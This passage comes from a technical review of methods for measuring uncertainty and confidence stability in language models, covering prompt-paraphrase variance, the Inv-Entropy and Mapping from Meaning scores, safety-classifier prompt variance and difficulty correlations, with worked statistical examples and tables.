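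The first plan also shows how a large dataset can create false confidence. Calculating the standard error from the spread of the 600 scores alone would give √(140/600) = 0.48, about a tenth of the real value, because this misses the variant's shift, which is the same for every score. In Messing's simulations, 95 percent intervals calculated this way captured the true value less often as the number of items grew.

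A pilot study can only measure the sources of variance that it varies, so a pilot with similar prompts will make it look as if prompts do not matter. Messing recommends treating the method as a diagnostic tool, not a mechanical rule.

### What the stable part represents

Repeated measurements can show whether a score's variation comes from items, prompts, models or noise, but not what the item variance consists of. Graham and colleagues' forecasts correlated at about 0.52 with the real CFOs' answers. Noise in the averaged forecasts limits that correlation to 0.99, so averaging even an unlimited number of runs would hardly improve it. Some of the remaining disagreement may be noise in the CFOs' own answers, and the rest comes from stable differences between what the model forecast and what the CFO thought. The stable part of the forecasts was more than a copy of the CFO's last answer, because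 the forecasts still predicted the new answer after Graham and colleagues controlled for the previous one.

Two stable measurements can also disagree with each other. In Reiter and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4 both had a mean kappa above 0.9 between runs, but GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8 percent of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6 percent. The tweets and definitions were the same, so the two models must have applied the definitions differently, and their consistency between runs gives no reason to prefer either model's labels.

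A perfectly stable output may contain no information. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of language models in some trials and asked them whether anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer in every scorable trial, altered or not, so the answer's AUROC was exactly 0.500. The model's confidence in that answer did vary, and distinguished altered from unaltered trials with an AUROC of 0.647.

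## Studies that compare stability with correctness

An ICC treats variation across equivalent prompts as error, but some researchers use that variation as the uncertainty score. If a model answers "titanium" under every wording of one question but names four different elements under equivalent wordings of another, its answer to the second is probably less certain. On this view, averaging over prompts discards useful information.

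Variation across prompts can be both measurement error and a useful signal if some questions produce more of it than others. Suppose three prompts give confidence values of 0.80, 0.80 and 0.80 for one answer, and 1.00, 0.40 and 1.00 for another. Both average 0.80, and any single value's departure from that average is measurement error. But if answers like the second are wrong more often, the standard deviation across prompts (0 and 0.28) is also a useful score. That score needs its own reliability check, because even when confidence values are normally distributed, its typical error is about 35 percent with five prompts and 19 percent with fifteen.

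In the titanium case, the answer stayed the same while the confidence changed, but a model can also change its answer while stating a confidence of 0.9 each time. Evidence that unstable answers tend to be wrong therefore does not show that answers with unstable confidence tend to be wrong.

### Variation in answers as a score

Gao, Zhang and colleagues published SPUQ, an early method of this kind for language models, in 2024. It randomly changes the wording of the prompt and the sampling temperature, then combines the variation in the outputs into one score.

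Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, offer a mathematical reason why this variation should reveal errors. They simplify answers to single numbers, with f* as the correct answer to an input and f as the model's answer. Equivalent wordings have the same f*, so if f changes between them, the model must be wrong for at least one. For small random rewordings of size σ that leave f* unchanged, they prove that

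variance of f / σ² ≈ |∇f|² sin² θ

where ∇f is the gradient, the direction and rate of the fastest increase in f, and θ is the angle between the gradients of f and f*.

Variation across wordings is evidence of error, but a lack of variation is not evidence of correctness, because a model can make the same error for every wording. Suppose an input has two coordinates, m for its meaning and w for its wording, and the correct answer is m. If the model answers m + 0.5w, rewordings that give w a standard deviation of 1 produce answers with a variance of 0.25. If the model answers m + 5, the variance is zero, although every answer is wrong by 5. The variance is also zero if the model answers −m.

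Song and colleagues propose a score called Inv-Entropy, which requires several perturbed versions of a question and several answers to each. An embedding model, which turns text into vectors, measures the similarity between each pair of questions and between each pair of answers. Dividing each row of similarities by its sum gives one table of probabilities for the questions, Pₓ, and another for the answers, P_y. The product P_yPₓ gives the probability of each question given each answer. If pᵢ is the probability of question i given its own answer, the score is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, averaged over random selections of one answer per question.

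Inv-Entropy cannot detect disagreement between answers to perfect paraphrases, because it depends on perturbations that differ at least a little in measured meaning. Suppose there are ten versions of a question, and every two versions have a similarity of 0.5. The score is 2.30 if all the answers are identical and 3.10 if they have nothing in common. If the versions have a similarity of 0.9, the second value falls to 2.43. If the embedding model treats them as identical, the score is 2.30 whatever the answers are. The paper's algorithm for writing perturbations creates differences in meaning by deleting keywords or replacing them with broader or narrower terms. The score therefore partly measures how much the answers respond to changes in meaning, and a high value does not simply indicate a failure of perturbation invariance.

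Song and colleagues report that Inv-Entropy outperforms existing methods based on meaning. Semantic entropy, one of their baselines, had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.68 on five datasets with GPT-3.5. They also propose an evaluation that measures how a score responds to the sampling temperature, which requires no correctness labels. That is a reasonable test of responsiveness, but a score could rise with temperature and still be useless for finding wrong answers.

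### Separating wording from sampling

One answer per paraphrase mixes the effect of wording with repeat noise. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, separate the two causes by taking several samples of each paraphrase:

total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance of the paraphrase means

The method turns the answers into vectors and adds up the variances over all dimensions, so two answers with similar meanings count as only slightly different. The arithmetic resembles that of the one-way ICC, but it applies to the answers to a single question. The total variance is the uncertainty score, and its second term is the part due to wording.

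They tested the score on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, with the number of samples held constant. The table gives the AUROC of the total variance with twelve samples per question. (The paper calls AUROC "calibration", but it measures discrimination.)

| Model | Dataset | 1 wording, 12 samples | 6 wordings, 2 samples each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | TriviaQA | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5 | Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
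| Llama 2 Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

This is good evidence for treating variation across wordings as a signal, at least for GPT-3.5 and the chat model. With GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, one sample from each of six wordings gave an AUROC of 0.849, better than twelve samples of one wording. The base model gained almost nothing. Raising the temperature also improved AUROC but reduced accuracy, which paraphrasing did not do. All three models are old, and newer ones may respond differently.

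Cox and colleagues also conclude that the chat model is more sensitive to wording than the base model, because wording accounts for a larger share of the variance. On TriviaQA, with two wordings and six samples of each, that share was 38.0 percent for the chat model and 34.0 percent for the base model. Sampling noise alone makes the means for the two wordings differ, so they compare these shares with a baseline of one divided by the number of samples per wording, here 16.7 percent.

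The difference between the models may be an artefact of the formula, which adds a small constant to the numerator and twice that constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A question with twelve identical answers therefore gets a share of 50 percent, even though wording had no effect on the answers. If the published values are averages over questions, a model that gives identical answers more often will look more sensitive to wording. This artefact should shrink as the baseline approaches 50 percent, and the gap between the models does shrink, from 4.0 points with two wordings to 0.7 with six. The AUROC results do not depend on this ratio.

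### Variation in the confidence itself

Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, tested whether a model is more often correct when its confidence is stable. They placed a learned prefix, a short series of vectors that acts like a prompt but contains no words, before each of 500 mathematics problems, and did not reword the prompt. They then added small random noise to the prefix eight times, had the model solve the problem each time, and calculated the average log probability of the tokens in each solution. They measured instability as the variance of those eight averages. Because the model wrote a new solution each time, the measure includes changes in the solution as well as changes in confidence.

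Problems with below-median variance had accuracy 17.2 to 29.0 points higher than the rest, depending on the model. Accuracy was measured in a separate run without noise. Because confident answers might be both more stable and more accurate, Gu and colleagues also sorted the problems into five groups by mean confidence and compared stable with unstable problems inside each group.

| Model | AUROC of stability | Accuracy gap at similar confidence |
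|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.668 | 5.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.687 | 11.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.683 | 23.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.709 | 30.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.745 | 8.7 points |

The stable problems had higher accuracy in all five models, and the difference was significant in four. In the fifth, variance had a correlation of −0.717 with mean confidence, so it added little to it. In the other four, stability seems to add some information, but how much is less certain because this second comparison used the accuracy of the noisy runs themselves. If noise sometimes makes a solution fail, it can raise the variance and lower the accuracy in the same run. It is also unclear whether ordinary rewording would give the same result as noise in a prefix.

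#### Is prompt variation the best warning sign?

Weng, Li and Martin (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification*, tested ordinary rewording. Each of seven vision-language models labeled content from two benchmarks as safe or unsafe under 15 equivalent prompts. The score was the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe" at the first token, read directly from the model's output without sampling, so there was little or no noise between repeated runs. Even so, an input's score had a standard deviation across prompts of 0.16 to 0.30 on average. Paraphrasing, measured as differences between prompts with the same output format, accounted for 87 percent of the variance.

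In all 14 combinations, the tenth of inputs with the most variation had more mistakes than the tenth with the least. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the UnsafeBench benchmark, 45.8 percent of decisions were wrong in the most variable tenth and 16.6 percent in the least variable. Part of this difference arises because prompts that disagree can't all be right. If six prompts label an image unsafe and nine label it safe, either 40 or 60 percent of the decisions must be wrong. Counting only the majority decision for each input avoids this problem. If the inputs within each tenth all had about the same split, the majority was wrong for roughly 35 percent of the most variable inputs and 16 percent of the least variable, so stability did carry information about correctness.

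Weng and colleagues found that other uncertainty signals usually worked better than the standard deviation of scores across prompts. They used the mean score from 15 prompts as each prediction, removed the most uncertain inputs and measured the quality of the remaining predictions. They ranked uncertainty by the standard deviation, by the entropy of the mean score, and by how close the score from one selected prompt was to 0.5. On nine of ten summary measures, another signal was best in more combinations than the standard deviation was, and on the tenth the standard deviation tied for first. It was still the best signal in 2 to 6 of the 14 combinations, depending on the measure. When they removed a tenth of the inputs, for example, entropy gave the lowest error in eight combinations and the standard deviation in six.

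A short calculation helps explain why entropy does well. If p is the unsafe probability under one prompt and μ is its mean over prompts, then

μ(1 − μ) = variance of p across prompts + mean of p(1 − p)

This is the same split that Cox and colleagues make, applied to a yes-or-no answer. The first term on the right is uncertainty due to wording, and the second is the uncertainty within each prompt. Suppose one image gets 0.1 and 0.9 from two prompts, and another gets 0.5 from both. Both images have a mean of 0.5, so μ(1 − μ) is 0.25 for each. The two terms are 0.16 and 0.09 for the first image, and 0 and 0.25 for the second. The standard deviation depends only on the first term, so by that measure the second image is perfectly certain. Ranking inputs by the entropy of the mean always gives the same order as ranking them by μ(1 − μ), so it takes both terms into account.

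### What averaging over prompts improves

If variation between prompts is error, averaging across prompts should improve the score. Weng and colleagues tested this with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −ln(probability given to the correct label), which penalises confident mistakes heavily. The 15-prompt mean had a lower NLL than the best single prompt in 13 of 14 combinations, and a lower calibration error in 10. The comparison favoured the single prompt, because they chose it using the test labels, which a deployed system would not have.

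Suppose two prompts give a safe image unsafe scores of 0.99 and 0.20. Their NLLs are 4.61 and 0.22, which average 2.41. The mean score is 0.595, and its NLL is 0.90. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the NLL of the mean score is never higher than the average of the prompts' NLLs. Convexity doesn't guarantee that the mean score beats the best single prompt, so that part of the result is an empirical finding.

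The improvement came mainly from correcting overconfidence. In each combination, the prompt with the median NLL had an average confidence 17.5 to 33.7 points above its accuracy. Averaging improved discrimination much less, and the mean typically had a higher AUROC than only about half of the 15 prompts. In every combination, the prompt with the median NLL did worse than a constant score of 0.5. A constant score of 0.403, the share of unsafe images in the training data, had a lower NLL than the 15-prompt mean for one of seven models on UnsafeBench and five of seven on HoliSafe-Bench.

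A prompt with a low NLL can even produce scores that rank examples in the wrong order. Weng and colleagues chose the single prompt with the lowest training NLL for Gemma 3 12B, and its AUROC on the UnsafeBench test set was 0.351, which means it tended to score safe images as more dangerous than unsafe ones. Its NLL was lowest because its mistakes were less confident than those of the other prompts, even though it made more of them.

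Labelled examples make averaging less necessary. If a developer uses them to choose one prompt and recalibrate its scores, that prompt has an average NLL of 0.546 on the same benchmark, compared with 0.566 for the recalibrated mean. On the other benchmark, without new labels, the mean does better, at 0.651 compared with 0.680 for the single prompt. Averaging therefore seems most useful when a system's future inputs may differ from the labelled ones. Even with averaging, the share of safe inputs flagged at a fixed threshold can still rise when the inputs change. With the recalibrated mean, a threshold set to flag 5 percent of safe inputs on UnsafeBench would flag 17.4 percent of those on HoliSafe-Bench.

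The method requires up to 15 queries per input, although three prompts typically gave 60 percent of the full reduction in NLL and five gave 76 percent.

### Do unstable answers mark hard questions?

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* compares uncertainty scores with problem difficulty, because a model can get a hard question right by luck or miss an easy one by mistake. It measures difficulty as the share of seven other language models that got the question wrong. The main tests use two sets of 500 mathematics problems, E2H-AMC and HARP. For perturbation inconsistency, a model answers seven versions of a problem, including a dialogue and a Chinese translation. The score is the share of the 21 pairs of answers that do not match.

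The table gives average rank correlations with difficulty. A positive value means the model's uncertainty was higher, or its output longer, on harder problems. The last column averages over both sets and includes only problems the model answered correctly.

| Score | E2H-AMC | HARP | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.486 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.508 | 0.509 | 0.437 |
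| Length of the solution | 0.489 | 0.573 | 0.535 |
| Stated confidence, as a number | 0.293 | 0.386 | Not given |
| Stated confidence, as a phrase | 0.338 | 0.291 | Not given |
| Token entropy | 0.262 | 0.236 | 0.142 |

Unstable answers were a better sign of difficulty than stated confidence or token entropy, and they were still better than token entropy when the model had answered correctly. Inconsistency also correlated positively with difficulty in nine further tests on reading, logic and general knowledge, at 0.24 to 0.48. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence, because the model gave it as a forecast, without solving the problem, whereas inconsistency was measured from seven attempted solutions. The averages also cover different numbers of models, from four to eight. Solution length, which is not a measure of confidence, was about as good a sign of difficulty as inconsistency.

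The difficulty measure is noisy too. When the researchers split the study's eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings had a median correlation of 0.463 on HARP and 0.818 on E2H-AMC. By the Spearman-Brown formula and the √ρ cap, even a perfect predictor of difficulty would correlate with measured difficulty at only about 0.78 on HARP and 0.94 on E2H-AMC.

Two cases from the study show how the inconsistency score can be misleading. On seven new versions of a problem about complex numbers, Qwen3-8B answered E twice and A three times, and gave no usable answer to the other two. The score is 0.81 because it counts missing answers as disagreement; without them, it would be 0.60. If long solutions to hard problems more often end without a usable answer, some of the correlation with difficulty comes from those failures. On an easier problem, the model answered the original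 version incorrectly but all seven new versions correctly. The score was zero, which accurately described the new answers but did not reflect the original error.

A high inconsistency score also doesn't mean that a stronger model would help. On the hardest E2H-AMC problems, GPT-5.4 answered 33 percent correctly and two smaller models answered none. On the next hardest group, GPT-5.4's advantage was larger, at 69 percent against 23 percent. The study therefore sent only problems with intermediate consistency to a stronger model, GPT-5.5. This beat the best alternative by at most 0.7 percentage points (two of the 280 questions) in three of four tests, and by 4.4 points in the fourth.

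### Do different scores agree?

A stability result for one uncertainty score may not apply to another, because the two may measure different things. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compares the confidence that 30 models stated on a scale from 0 to 10 with the token probability they gave to their chosen option. Across individual questions, the average correlation was 0.135. When the study averaged both scores over the questions in each setting (a combination of task, model and prompt), the correlation between settings was 0.48. Settings with higher stated confidence therefore tended to have higher token probabilities, but this is little help in judging which individual answers to trust.

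Unreliable scores would weaken the correlation. If both measures had a reliability of 0.5, Spearman's correction would raise it from 0.135 to 0.27, which is still low. The study did not measure the reliabilities, so the underlying association could be stronger than 0.27. Many models also stated confidence near the top of the scale for nearly all their answers, which left little variation to correlate with another measure.

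The study distinguishes the correlation between two scores from how close they are to each other and to the model's accuracy. Two scores can correlate perfectly while differing by a constant amount, and they can be close to each other while both are far from the model's accuracy. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher average correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118), though the difference was not quite significant. But the average calibration error of their stated confidence was much larger (0.287 against 0.191). On one task, recognising humorous edits of names, stated confidence and token probability correlated fairly strongly even though accuracy was low. Scores therefore need to be compared with correctness even when they agree with each other.

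### What correctness can validate

Correctness is a useful check, but the usual statistics mix the quality of the confidence score with the model's skill at the task. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the two in people, gives a simple illustration. Suppose a model chooses between two options, and its evidence for the correct one follows a normal distribution with a mean of μ and a standard deviation of 1. It chooses correctly when the evidence is positive, and its confidence is the size of the evidence, ignoring the sign. This model uses its evidence perfectly at every level of skill, but the AUROC of its confidence still rises with its accuracy:

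| μ | Accuracy | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 93% | 0.90 |

Under these assumptions, an AUROC of 0.80 is therefore ideal for a model with 84 percent accuracy but disappointing for one with 93 percent. A researcher who finds that a more stable score has a higher AUROC should check whether that score came from a more accurate model or an easier set of questions. Dai and Wang report metacognitive efficiency, which is meant to remove the effect of accuracy. Comparing two scores for the same answers also avoids this effect. Weng and colleagues did this by fixing the predictions and changing only the uncertainty ranking.

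Good confidence scores can also accompany wrong answers. If a model has a well-founded confidence of 60 percent in each of 100 answers, about 40 should be wrong, and none of those errors is evidence against the score. The AUROC for these answers would be only 0.5, but the model could not rank them better without more evidence.

With enough labelled answers, a researcher can tell which of two wordings gives better confidence values on average. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.60 for a set of answers under one wording and 0.70 under another. If the true accuracy is 70 percent, the researcher needs about 180 labelled answers for an 80 percent chance of rejecting an accuracy of 60 percent at the 5 percent significance level. Rejecting it would favour the second wording for the set as a whole, but 0.70 could still be too high for half of the answers and too low for the other half.

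Labelling errors distort these statistics. If 4 of 14 answers marked wrong were correct, as in Meyer and colleagues' hand check, and had confidence scores typical of correct answers, a true AUROC of 0.90 would appear as (10/14) × 0.90 + (4/14) × 0.50 = 0.79. Other errors can favour stable scores. Cox and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to mark answers, including its own. The marking prompt included the reference answer, which should prevent most mistakes. But if a model gives the same false answer under every wording, and the marker accepts it because of a shared misconception, that stability will count as a success.
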